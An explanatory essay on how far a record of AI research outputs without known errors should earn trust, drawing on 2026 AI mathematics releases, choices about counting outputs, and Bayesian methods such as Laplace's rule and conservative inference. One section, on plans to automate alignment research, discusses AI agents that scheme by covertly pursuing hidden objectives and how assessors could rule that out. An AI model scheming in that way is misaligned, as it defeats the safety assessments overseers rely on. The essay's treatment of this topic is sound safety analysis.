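# How much trust a track record of correct AI research outputs should earn

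## The decision that a track record is meant to support

An AI research system is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a code editor, a literature search or a proof checker, and takes research from a question to a written result. Whoever receives the result has to decide how far to rely on it. They can check it, which takes time, or they can go by how the system's earlier results turned out. People often judge colleagues, laboratories and suppliers by their past work, and often sensibly. For an AI system, how much a record without known errors should count depends a good deal on what one wants to conclude from it.

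By the autumn of 2026, such systems were doing substantial research unaided. By OpenAI's own estimate in *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how two academics at Purdue University used ordinary subscriptions costing 800 dollars a month to run groups of coding agents. They gave the agents a topic or a whole field, but no scientific ideas, and told them to make progress and not to stop. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in optimisation theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts, and proposals for 8 programmes of laboratory experiments.

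### Why checking becomes the scarce resource

The two academics could not read all 53 items. At three working days per item, which they consider short for a careful check, the work would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they add that this does not establish what fraction of the rest is sound.

Machines can do some of the checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that about ten thousand agents had proved, in 88 hours, that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Verifying the proof in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, took another 17 hours. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month, independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report. Among other things, they still had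 to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one the report claims to prove.

If a researcher can produce k times as many manuscripts while the number of reviewers stays fixed, the time available to check each one falls to roughly 1/k of what it was, as *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out. The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems could relieve the shortage by doing the reviewing as well. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomised study of 103 teams that assessed whether published research could be reproduced. Teams of people scored 94%, people with AI assistance 91%, and teams led by AI about 37%. Such figures go out of date quickly, though. In the Purdue runs, agents had found and corrected every error that the two academics know of before any person looked.

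So people ration their checking, and the producer's reputation is a natural thing to ration it by. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, worked out the consequences in a small economic model. A reader faces a paper whose author has reputation ρ, by which Kuhle means the probability that the paper is correct. A correct result brings the reader a value V, an incorrect one does damage D, and a check costs c and, in the simplest version, catches every error. Trusting the paper yields ρV − (1 − ρ)D on average, and checking it first yields ρV − c. Checking therefore beats trusting only while (1 − ρ)D exceeds c, and the reader does better to trust once

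ρ ≥ 1 − c/D.

Suppose a check takes three days and a wrong result would waste sixty. The reader then trusts any author who is right at least 95% of the time. If so many papers arrive that a checker's time becomes twice as valuable, the same check uses the equivalent of six days, and 90% is enough, even though the author is no more reliable. In Kuhle's model, this continues as papers become easier to write. Readers still check as many papers as they have time for, but the share they check shrinks toward zero, and they use or ignore nearly all the rest based on the author's reputation alone.

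The model contains no data, and it assumes the reader knows ρ, which nobody knows for an AI system. Readers have to infer it from past work, which is why Gusev and Bernal Neira want a measured record instead of a reputation. They propose that a field let agents take over judging a kind of result when audits with the current AI model show that agents judge it no worse than people do, and that people take it back when an audit shows otherwise.

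### The plan to hand over alignment research

The stakes are highest in alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Human researchers may be too few and too slow to keep pace with fast-improving AI systems, so a leading proposal is to have AI systems do more and more of this work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets out this plan step by step in order to criticise it.

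They picture AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on alignment techniques for its successor, Agent N+1. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, a calibrated estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. An agent schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Estimates are calibrated if claims given a probability of 95% turn out true about 95% of the time. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The sequence has to start with an Agent 0 that is not scheming, and it depends on the hope that each increase in capability is small enough for the older agent to handle.

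People delegate more at each step. Early on, agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor the outputs of other models, while people choose the targets, judge what the experiments mean and write the safety assessment. What OpenAI told Fortune (2026) about its research in general still fits that stage, with people setting the priorities and judging which results to pursue. Later, agents invent the research paradigms and the metrics and increasingly write the assessments too. Bowkis and colleagues compare people's role at that point to that of a funding body looking over the results of its grants.

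In outline, people hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at all relevant alignment tasks. Somebody has to judge when that has happened, and much of the evidence will be the agents' past work. But past work is better evidence about some tasks than about others. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success on which experts reliably agree. A *fuzzy task* lacks such criteria, though people may still judge it well, as when they say whether a photograph shows a bus. A *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so reviewers can approve wrong answers without noticing. One example is deciding what a set of honesty tests on today's model implies about a more capable one, and a safety assessment contains many such decisions.

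Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which sets out OpenAI's approach, proposes building only a "minimal viable product", an automated alignment researcher, and having people evaluate its work instead of producing their own. Under Joshua Clymer's 2025 proposal, which Bowkis and colleagues name as one of their models, developers would hand the remaining safety work to AI agents once the agents are more capable and more trustworthy than the researchers they replace. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes AI labour that safely matches top human experts at alignment research from a full "hand-off", after which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good.

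In Leike's version, a track record mattered very little, because people were to mistrust the system throughout and discard whatever they could not rigorously evaluate. He thought this feasible because evaluating research is easier than producing it. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than a thousand hours to produce and perhaps twelve to review, and reviewing committees still agree on acceptance 77% of the time. He may well be right about a single paper, but the Purdue agents produced in weeks what a person would need months to check. Discarding everything unchecked would then mean discarding most of the output, which makes it tempting to relax the rule for a system that has been right so far.

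### Three hundred outputs and no known error

Suppose a research group has accepted 300 outputs from one AI system. An *output* is a finished piece of research work that can be right or wrong, such as a proof, a data analysis, an experiment with its conclusion, or a safety assessment. A list of topics worth exploring doesn't count, because it makes no claim that could turn out false. The group ran its usual checks on each output before accepting it, and nobody has found an error in any of them since. A full check of output 301 would take one of the group's few specialists days, and a colleague suggests that after 300 good results the group could skip it.

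The group has a *clean record*, meaning a run of outputs in which nobody has found an error. Such a run can still contain errors, as the Purdue agents' work shows. They built a program that computes bounds for optimisation problems and attaches to each bound a certificate that a separate program can check. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems, and all 269 looked equally good until a later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. When the agents rechecked the old results, only 188 passed. The audit did not show any bound to be false, but the justification for many of them was invalid.

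The group wants to know the *error rate*, the chance that an output of a stated kind from a stated system contains an error that matters, such as a missing case in a proof rather than a misspelt name. The kind of output has to be stated because systems are better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A failed task is not the same as a wrong result that somebody accepted, but a single error rate averaged over such different kinds of work would describe none of them.

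Members of the group will have expectations about the system before they look at the 300 outputs. Suppose one member has used similar systems and expects an error in about one output in fifty, while another has seen such systems go badly wrong and expects one in five. These initial beliefs about the error rate are their *priors*. Their *posteriors* are what they should believe after taking the record into account. Both should now expect fewer errors than they did. How much each should lower their estimate depends on how firmly they held their prior and how likely the group's checks were to catch an error.

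### What the group may want to conclude

People may have to use the same 300 outputs to judge whether the next output is correct, whether the next thousand are all correct, whether an output of another kind is correct, and whether an output from another model is correct.

The colleague who wants to skip a check is asking only about the next output. This is the question a record bears on most directly, provided that output 301 comes from the same stream as the first 300. Statisticians call past and future outputs *exchangeable* when any pattern of right and wrong results is exactly as probable as the same pattern shuffled. For example, an error in output 12 and none in output 301 must be as likely as the reverse. This is a reasonable assumption if the group gives the system its problems in random order. It fails if the group began with the easy problems and kept the hard ones for later, because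 the first 300 outputs are then not a fair sample of what follows.

The chance that the next output is right can be very different from the chance that the next thousand are all right. Suppose the error rate were known to be one in a thousand and errors were independent. The next output would be right with a probability of 99.9%, but the chance that the next thousand were all right would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A group that only publishes its results can tolerate an occasional mistake and correct it later, but it needs assurance that every output is right if it plans to build a long argument in which any one faulty step would invalidate the conclusion.

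A track record may not carry over when the group wants to use it for a different kind of work. Suppose the 300 outputs are mostly proofs and data analyses, and the system now gives its opinion on whether a new model is safe to deploy. The proofs were crisp tasks, but this one is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Even within mathematics, a record built on exercises may not hold for open problems. Whether the record carries over depends on what the two kinds of work have in common, which the group can't determine by counting more proofs.

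The developer then replaces the model. The new model may have the same product name and do better on every published test, but it produced none of the 300 outputs. The group can treat the old record as a reason for optimism about the new model, but only with a further argument about what the two models share.

In the plan for alignment research, all four questions come up at once. The safety assessment for Agent N+1 draws on many of Agent N's outputs, and some of those that matter most are judgements that people cannot reliably mark right or wrong. Agent N+1 then takes over part of the research with no track record of its own. Bowkis and colleagues therefore add a requirement for assessing any agent that will do such research. Besides the chance that the agent is not scheming, assessors must estimate the chance that people will be able to evaluate its outputs well enough to assess the next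 agent.

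## Building the record: what to count and what to leave out

The counts in "300 outputs and no known error" depend on how the group decided what to treat as one output, what made an output correct, who would judge that, and which of the system's attempts to include. Mathematics is a good example of how much these choices matter, because AI systems have produced many results there since 2025 and a proof is either valid or not.

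### What counts as one output

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a batch of results from a model it had not made public. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 preprints on 372 problems. The numbers differ because OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into families. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Counting manuscripts instead of families therefore makes the record almost twice as long for the same work.

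The number of errors also depends on the unit. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. This can be counted as one mistake or as three bad manuscripts out of 722 (0.4%). OpenAI also revised 14 others, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists the faults as problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. If all 14 count as errors, the total is 17 out of 722 (2.4%). A wrong citation usually doesn't affect a theorem, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some of the corrected papers had faults that invalidated their conclusions. The share with a known serious error in October was therefore between 0.4% and 2.4%, and narrowing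 that range would require reading the revisions.

A sensible unit for a group that wants to rely on results is the smallest piece of work that can fail by itself. A theorem with three corollaries that all fail if the theorem is false should count once.

### What counts as correct

A valid proof can be mistaken for a new one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects these problems on a website that marks each as open or solved. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site only means that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had proved nothing new, but it had done something useful by finding published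 solutions that Bloom had missed. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) later presented the ten results that way.

Google DeepMind went through the same website more systematically with its Gemini models. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), which summarises the case study, reports that the AI system screened 700 problems marked as open and human experts evaluated its output. The experts classed 13 problems as addressed. Solutions to 8 of these were already in the literature, and the other 5 solutions were "seemingly novel". The yield is 1.9% if any correct answer counts and 0.7% if only new ones do.

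The "seemingly" is sensible, because novelty is hard to establish. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that one problem credited to AI, number 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A result that OpenAI announced in August also looked less original after Scientific American found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

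A valid and new proof may still answer a different question from the one people meant to ask. In an earlier project, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent over 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and the agent resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) reviewed those nine in *FrontierMath Erdős* and found that they came from seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. One of the others depended on the meaning of "density". The agent had disproved the conjecture under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open. For another problem, it had settled only a variant.

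Which definition to use depends on what the record is for. A group that wants to build on a theorem can count it even if it once appeared in an exam. But if the group wants to know how well the system does on unsolved problems, it should leave out rediscovered results, since the model may have reproduced them from its training data. A valid proof of the wrong statement should never count as correct.

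### Who judged it

Computer checking removes much of the judgement, though not all of it. Bloom also worked with Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, on a test of 68 conjectures from his website. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a solution counts only if it is a complete proof or disproof in Lean. A second program, Comparator, confirms that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture and adds no assumptions. Users still have to trust these programs and the translation of each conjecture into Lean. Fifty of the translations came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one.

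About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release have a Lean proof, according to Infobae, which cites OpenAI's repository. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. A single error rate for the whole batch would be misleading, because the Lean proofs would make the unchecked arguments look safer than they are.

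Even a result with a Lean proof can contain an unchecked part. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on fluid flow does not match the written report. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A careful record would count the Lean proof as correct and list the written one as unverified.

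When people judge the outputs, the count depends on who the judges are and which verdicts they can give. First Proof is a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It first claimed six likely successes and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. For a second round, the organisers ran four AI systems and had thirty referees review 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. That total combines the results of four systems, so it does not show that any one of them solved seven. The referees could also ask for major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof, so anyone compiling a record has to decide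 whether to count such a proof as a success.

### Which attempts form the denominator

Epoch's test shows how much a figure can change while the proofs stay the same. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and no human help or internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

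Astra's official count of two solutions depends on how Epoch applied its cost limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered the run at an older model's prices, and the attempts that hit the limit had really cost $545 to $572. Epoch then recalculated the costs and disqualified a third solution, which had exceeded the limit at $405. Epoch also made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems, using more than $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

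| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Conjectures Astra solved in one attempt for at most 300 dollars | 2 of 68 (3%) |
| Conjectures Astra solved in the same run before the price correction | 3 of 68 (4%) |
| Conjectures Astra solved in at least one of Epoch's attempts | 5 of 68 (7%) |
| Successful attempts, on the 61 conjectures Astra tried more than once | 14 of 192 (7%) |
| Conjectures that anyone had solved by 29 October 2026 | 17 of 68 (25%) |

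The 17 in the bottom row come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that lists solutions from any source, with or without AI. Many of them come from OpenAI's October release. Ten of the 14 successful attempts concern just two conjectures, which Astra solved every time, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think those ten contain six distinct arguments.

None of these percentages is an error rate. In the official run, the failed attempts used up their budget without producing a verified proof, so they didn't mislead anyone. An error rate is the share of a system's finished outputs that are wrong, so the denominator has to include every output the system presents as finished, even those a checker later rejects. A system that gives up when it is stuck can have a very low success rate and still be safe to believe when it claims a result. A system that always submits an answer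 might solve more problems but be wrong much more often.

Abandoned attempts still belong in the notes, since they show how the successes came about. If researchers run a system five times and keep the most convincing answer, the record applies to future outputs made the same way, and a single run may do worse. OpenAI says that most of its October results followed one fixed procedure but names exceptions, including a result on the Riemann zeta function. Those exceptions need a separate entry.

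### What happens when only successes appear

Developers choose which results to publish. In August 2026, OpenAI presented "a selection of ten results" in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that it did not disclose how many. Terence Tao had made the general complaint in a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

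OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it said it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. The 372 published families correspond to about 9% of them. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as those the company judged significant enough to publish. The remaining 3,600 or so problems could include some that the model failed to solve, some that it solved in an uninteresting way, and some for which it produced a wrong proof that OpenAI caught. Only the wrong proofs bear on the error rate, and an outsider would need to know how many there were to estimate it. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model could not solve, which would help if OpenAI included the failed attempts.

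Suppose two developers hold back every proof they find to be wrong. Developer A's system produces 400 finished proofs, of which 20 are wrong. Developer B's system produces 760, of which 380 are wrong. If both developers catch every error, each publishes 380 correct proofs, and their public records look identical even though the systems' error rates are 5% and 50%.

Now suppose their checks miss one error in ten. Developer A publishes 382 proofs with 2 errors, and Developer B publishes 418 with 38 errors, or about 9%. Each record looks clean until somebody finds a mistake in it, so a clean published record is compatible with almost any error rate in the system behind it. Such a record can be fair evidence about the developer's next publication, which will go through the same checks, but it is poor evidence about what a customer will get from running the model directly.

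### Why recent outputs count for less

Errors in research can take a long time to surface. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In OpenAI's work, the sign error came to light within a day and the mismatch between the Lean proof and the written report on fluid flow within a month, but these were prominent results that many people wanted to examine. It is unclear who found the sign error, since Infobae reports that outside experts did and Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI did in an internal audit.

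Most of the 722 manuscripts will have had far fewer readers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If nobody could follow a paper, the lack of reported errors is little evidence that it is correct.

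The effect of delay is easy to work out once one assumes how long errors take to surface. Suppose that every error eventually comes out through later use, and that half of those still hidden come out in each year. (Errors that never come out are a matter for the detection rate, the share of existing errors that the checks in use would find.) The chance that an error has surfaced t years after acceptance is then

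1 − 2^(−t).

The chance that an error has surfaced is about 6% after one month, 50% after one year and 88% after three. If the group accepted its 300 outputs at a steady pace over the past year, the average chance is 28%. Later use has then tested the record about as thoroughly as if it had fully tested 84 outputs and none of the others. With an error rate of 2%, on average the record would contain six errors, and fewer than two would have surfaced by now.

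If the group waited three years without accepting further outputs, the average chance would rise to 91%, and the same absence of reported errors would count for about 273 outputs. Fast growth has the opposite effect. When a system's production doubles every three months, half of everything it has ever produced is less than three months old, so the record can become very long while staying almost untested by use. The one-year figure is an assumption. A group should replace it with the delays it has seen in its own field, and expect longer ones for results that few people use.

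### What a usable record has to state

Someone who did not build the record should be able to recalculate its figures under a different definition. For that, it has to state:

- the kind of work, and what counts as one output;
- whether "correct" means true, new, or an answer to the question asked;
- who or what judged each output, with machine-checked proofs counted separately;
- how many finished outputs the system delivered, including rejected ones, and how many attempts went into them;
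- which model did the work, with what budget and how much human help;
- when the group accepted each output, and who has used or re-examined it since.

The group goes back to its files with this list and counts each theorem together with its corollaries as one output, which leaves 300. It counts an output as correct if the output is true and answers the question the group asked. Novelty doesn't matter, because the group wants to build on the results. It also separates the proofs that Lean has checked from the work that only the group's own specialists have read.

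Rejected outputs matter most for the colleague who wants to skip the check on output 301, because all 300 accepted outputs passed a check first. If the specialists had also rejected 30 outputs for errors, the system would have delivered 330 outputs with at least 30 errors. An unchecked output would then have had roughly a 9% chance of being wrong, even if the accepted ones had no known errors. This group's log shows no rejections or discarded runs. All 300 finished outputs the system delivered over the past year passed, so the count of zero known errors applies to its work as delivered.

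## Estimating the error rate from a record without known errors

An estimated error rate of zero is likely to be too optimistic for a system that has not yet failed, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Dividing the number of errors by the number of outputs gives that estimate for the group's record (0/300), but nobody in the group believes that the system never errs. A system that errs in one output out of a thousand would still produce 300 clean outputs in a row about 74% of the time.

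The standard calculations assume that the checks catch every error, that every output is equally likely to contain one, and that errors in different outputs are independent. If the checks miss errors or several outputs share the same error, the record justifies less trust than these calculations imply.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the probability of another success after an unbroken run of successes. Zabell (1989) writes this probability as a ratio of two integrals. The calculation takes four steps, where θ is the unknown error rate.

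1. Before looking at any outputs, treat every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is the uniform prior.
2. For any given θ, the chance that n outputs in a row are correct is (1 − θ)^n.
3. Since nobody knows θ, average that chance over all its possible values. The average is the area under the curve (1 − θ)^n between 0 and 1, which is 1/(n + 1).
4. The same average for n + 1 correct outputs in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing it by the first average gives the chance that the next output is correct, given that the first n were:

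(n + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which in effect adds two imaginary outputs to the record, one right and one wrong. For the group, it gives a 301/302 (99.7%) chance that output 301 is correct, and a 1/302 (about 0.33%) chance that it contains an error. If k of the n outputs had contained errors, the chance that the next output is correct would be (n − k + 1)/(n + 2). A single error among the 300 would therefore double the estimated chance of an error in the next output, to 2/302.

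On these figures, the colleague who wants to skip the check on output 301 has a good case. If a check takes three days and a wrong result would waste sixty, as in the earlier example, skipping it saves three days and loses about a fifth of a day on average.

### How high the error rate could still be

The group may want a cautious figure as well as an average one. It can ask how high the error rate would have to be before a clean record of this length became surprising, and statisticians commonly draw that line at a chance of 5%. Setting (1 − θ)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for θ gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

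1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 outputs the bound is 0.99%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the bound at about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 outputs. The rule works because (1 − θ)^n is close to e^(−nθ) when θ is small, and e^(−nθ) falls to 0.05 when nθ reaches 2.996.

Strictly, this means that a system with an error rate above 1% would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the error rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, since a probability for the error rate itself requires a prior. With the uniform prior the two readings are nearly the same, because the posterior chance that the error rate exceeds θ is (1 − θ)^(n + 1), as if the group had seen one more clean output. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give an example from software that acts only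 on demand, such as the program that shuts down a reactor. With the uniform prior, 4,602 demands without failure give 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in a thousand demands, while the same claim without a prior takes 4,603.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed (95%) | Clean outputs needed (99%) | Time for the 95% figure at 300 outputs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1 year |
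| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 100 years |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many clean outputs, and few models stay in use for even a tenth of the time listed in the bottom row. Developers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it does no worse.

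### From the next output to a long run

Suppose the group wants to build a long argument on the system's next m outputs, all of which have to be correct. The derivation hardly changes. The average chance of n + m correct outputs in a row is 1/(n + m + 1), and dividing it by the average for the first n gives

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

The record of 300 correct outputs makes output 301 look almost certain to be correct, but the probability that another 300 will all be correct is 301/601, or about 50%. For the next 1,000 outputs it is 23%, and for the next 3,000 about 9%.

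Because the error rate is uncertain, these figures can't be calculated by treating it as known to be 1/302. That would give a 37% chance of no errors in the next 300 outputs and about a one in 20,000 chance of none in the next 3,000, and both are too low. The true rate may be far below 1/302, in which case a long clean run is likely, or well above it, in which case several errors are likely. The group should expect about one error in the next 300 outputs on average, but that average combines many futures with no errors and some with several. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues warn against the related shortcut of taking a cautious failure probability for the next demand and raising the corresponding success probability to the power m.

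Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern for programs that run continuously. They treated failures as arriving at random at an unknown constant rate, with all rates equally likely beforehand. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is

t₀/(t + t₀).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for some time without failure has even odds of running as long again without one. They were writing about requirements such as the one for passenger aircraft, which allows less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. An engineer who starts with no opinion and wants even odds of a billion hours without failure would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

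To see whether a better-informed prior could close the gap, Littlewood and Strigini looked for priors that would justify giving a program even odds of running for a million hours after a test of only a thousand. In one, the engineer believed before the test that the program had a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours. In another, the figure was 49.9%. The test therefore added about four percentage points in the first case and a tenth of a point in the second. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that very high confidence has to come mostly from prior belief, and that this belief needs its own scientific foundation.

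### How much two different priors matter

The group has a milder version of the same problem. One member expected an error in one output out of fifty, and another expected one in five. The number of earlier outputs that would have given each member the same confidence is a convenient measure of how firmly they believed their estimate.

Suppose the optimist's belief is worth 50 earlier outputs, one of them wrong, and the pessimist's is worth 5, also with one wrong. Adding the 300 clean outputs gives the optimist an error rate of 1/350, or 0.29%, and the pessimist 1/305, or 0.33%. They started a factor of ten apart, and the record has brought them almost into agreement. (Laplace's uniform prior belongs to the same family, with two earlier outputs and one of them wrong.)

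A firmly held prior changes less in response to the same record. If the pessimist's view rested on 500 outputs from similar systems, 100 of them wrong, the new estimate would be 100/800, or 12.5%. But someone with that experience should find 300 clean outputs in a row almost impossible to believe, and might reasonably suspect that this system differs from the others or that the group's checks are missing its errors.

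Agreement about the next output doesn't help much in predicting a long run. The optimist with 50 earlier outputs should give the next 300 a 54% chance of all being correct, and the pessimist with 5 should give them a 50% chance. Both priors spread belief smoothly over the possible error rates and assign no probability to the system never making errors.

### Old objections to the uniform prior

Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), he took the Earth to be 5,000 years old, which meant 1,826,213 sunrises. Under the rule, the chance that the sun fails to rise tomorrow is then one in 1,826,215. Many readers have found that figure absurd and rejected the rule. They overlooked his explanation that the figure is for someone who knows only the number of past sunrises, and that anyone who understands why the sun rises should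 be much more confident that it will.

I think Laplace's defence is fair as far as it goes.

 

A research group, too, usually knows more about its system than the length of its record. The rule also has a deeper problem with long runs. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses its odd consequence for a universal law, such as "every future output will be correct". After n correct outputs, the probability that the next m are all correct is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which shrinks to zero as m grows without limit, however large n is. Someone who starts from a uniform prior therefore always gives such a law zero probability.

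The philosopher C. D. Broad showed in 1918 that the difficulty remains when the class is finite. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) recounts his argument, which assumes that the number of things with some property in a class of N is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N. If all n things examined so far have the property, the chance that all N do is (n + 1)/(N + 1), so a general law becomes probable only when one has examined nearly the whole class.

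A finite class suits the group's case well because the developer will eventually replace the model. If the model delivers 3,300 outputs before then, the chance that all are correct, given that the first 300 were, is 301/3,301, the same 9% as before. To raise that chance to 95%, the group would have to check 3,135 of the outputs and find no errors, so the record would save it very little work.

Scientists come to trust general laws on much less evidence. The mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys concluded that the problem was the prior, and they gave the law itself some probability from the start. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule that did the same in 1932, and Jeffreys published essentially the same rule for finite classes a year later. Jeffreys's version, according to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability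 Revisited* (2008), sets aside one share of the prior for the possibility that none of the class has the property and another for the possibility that all of it does.

For the group, the repair means giving some prior probability to an error rate of exactly zero. Suppose it gives this a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over all error rates. A faultless system is certain to produce 300 clean outputs, while the average chance for the others is 1/301. The posterior probability that the system is faultless is then

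0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/301) = 301/302,

or 99.7%. The chance that the next 300 outputs are all correct jumps from 50% to 99.8%. Even a sceptic who gave faultlessness a prior probability of only 1% would now have to put it at 75%.

That is far too easy. The group spread half of its prior evenly over the possible error rates, which implies that a system with any faults is wrong half the time on average. Such a system would almost certainly have made an error in 300 outputs, so the clean record leaves faultlessness as nearly the only explanation. But the group was worried about systems that are wrong once in a few hundred outputs, and the even spread gives those hardly any weight. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call the apparent caution of this prior deceptive, because a prior that starts out very pessimistic can make people confident very quickly.

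### Assuming the worst about everything else

Strigini and Povyakalo's remedy is a form of *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the part of the prior that they can defend, here the probability p that the system is faultless. They then find the prior consistent with p that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

Take p = 0.5 and ask about the next 300 outputs. Suppose first that a faulty system would have one particular error rate q. Whether the prediction is good or bad depends on q:

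- If q is one in ten, the system would have failed already, so the record all but proves it faultless and the chance of 300 more correct outputs is practically 100%.
- If q is one in a hundred, the chance is 96%.
- If q is one in a thousand, the chance is 89%, since such a system could easily have survived so far.
- If q is one in ten thousand, the chance rises again to 98.5%, because even a faulty system would probably get through the next 300.

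The worst value is in between, and a little algebra finds it. Let x be the chance that the faulty system produces 300 clean outputs, so that x = (1 − q)^300. Its chance of producing 600 is x². By Bayes' theorem, the chance of 300 more correct outputs is

(0.5 + 0.5x²)/(0.5 + 0.5x) = (1 + x²)/(1 + x).

This is smallest when x² + 2x − 1 = 0, which gives x = √2 − 1, or 0.414, and corresponds to a q of about one error in 341 outputs. The chance is then 2(√2 − 1), or about 83%. Such a system has a fair chance of making no errors in its first 300 outputs and a better than even chance of making at least one in the next 300.

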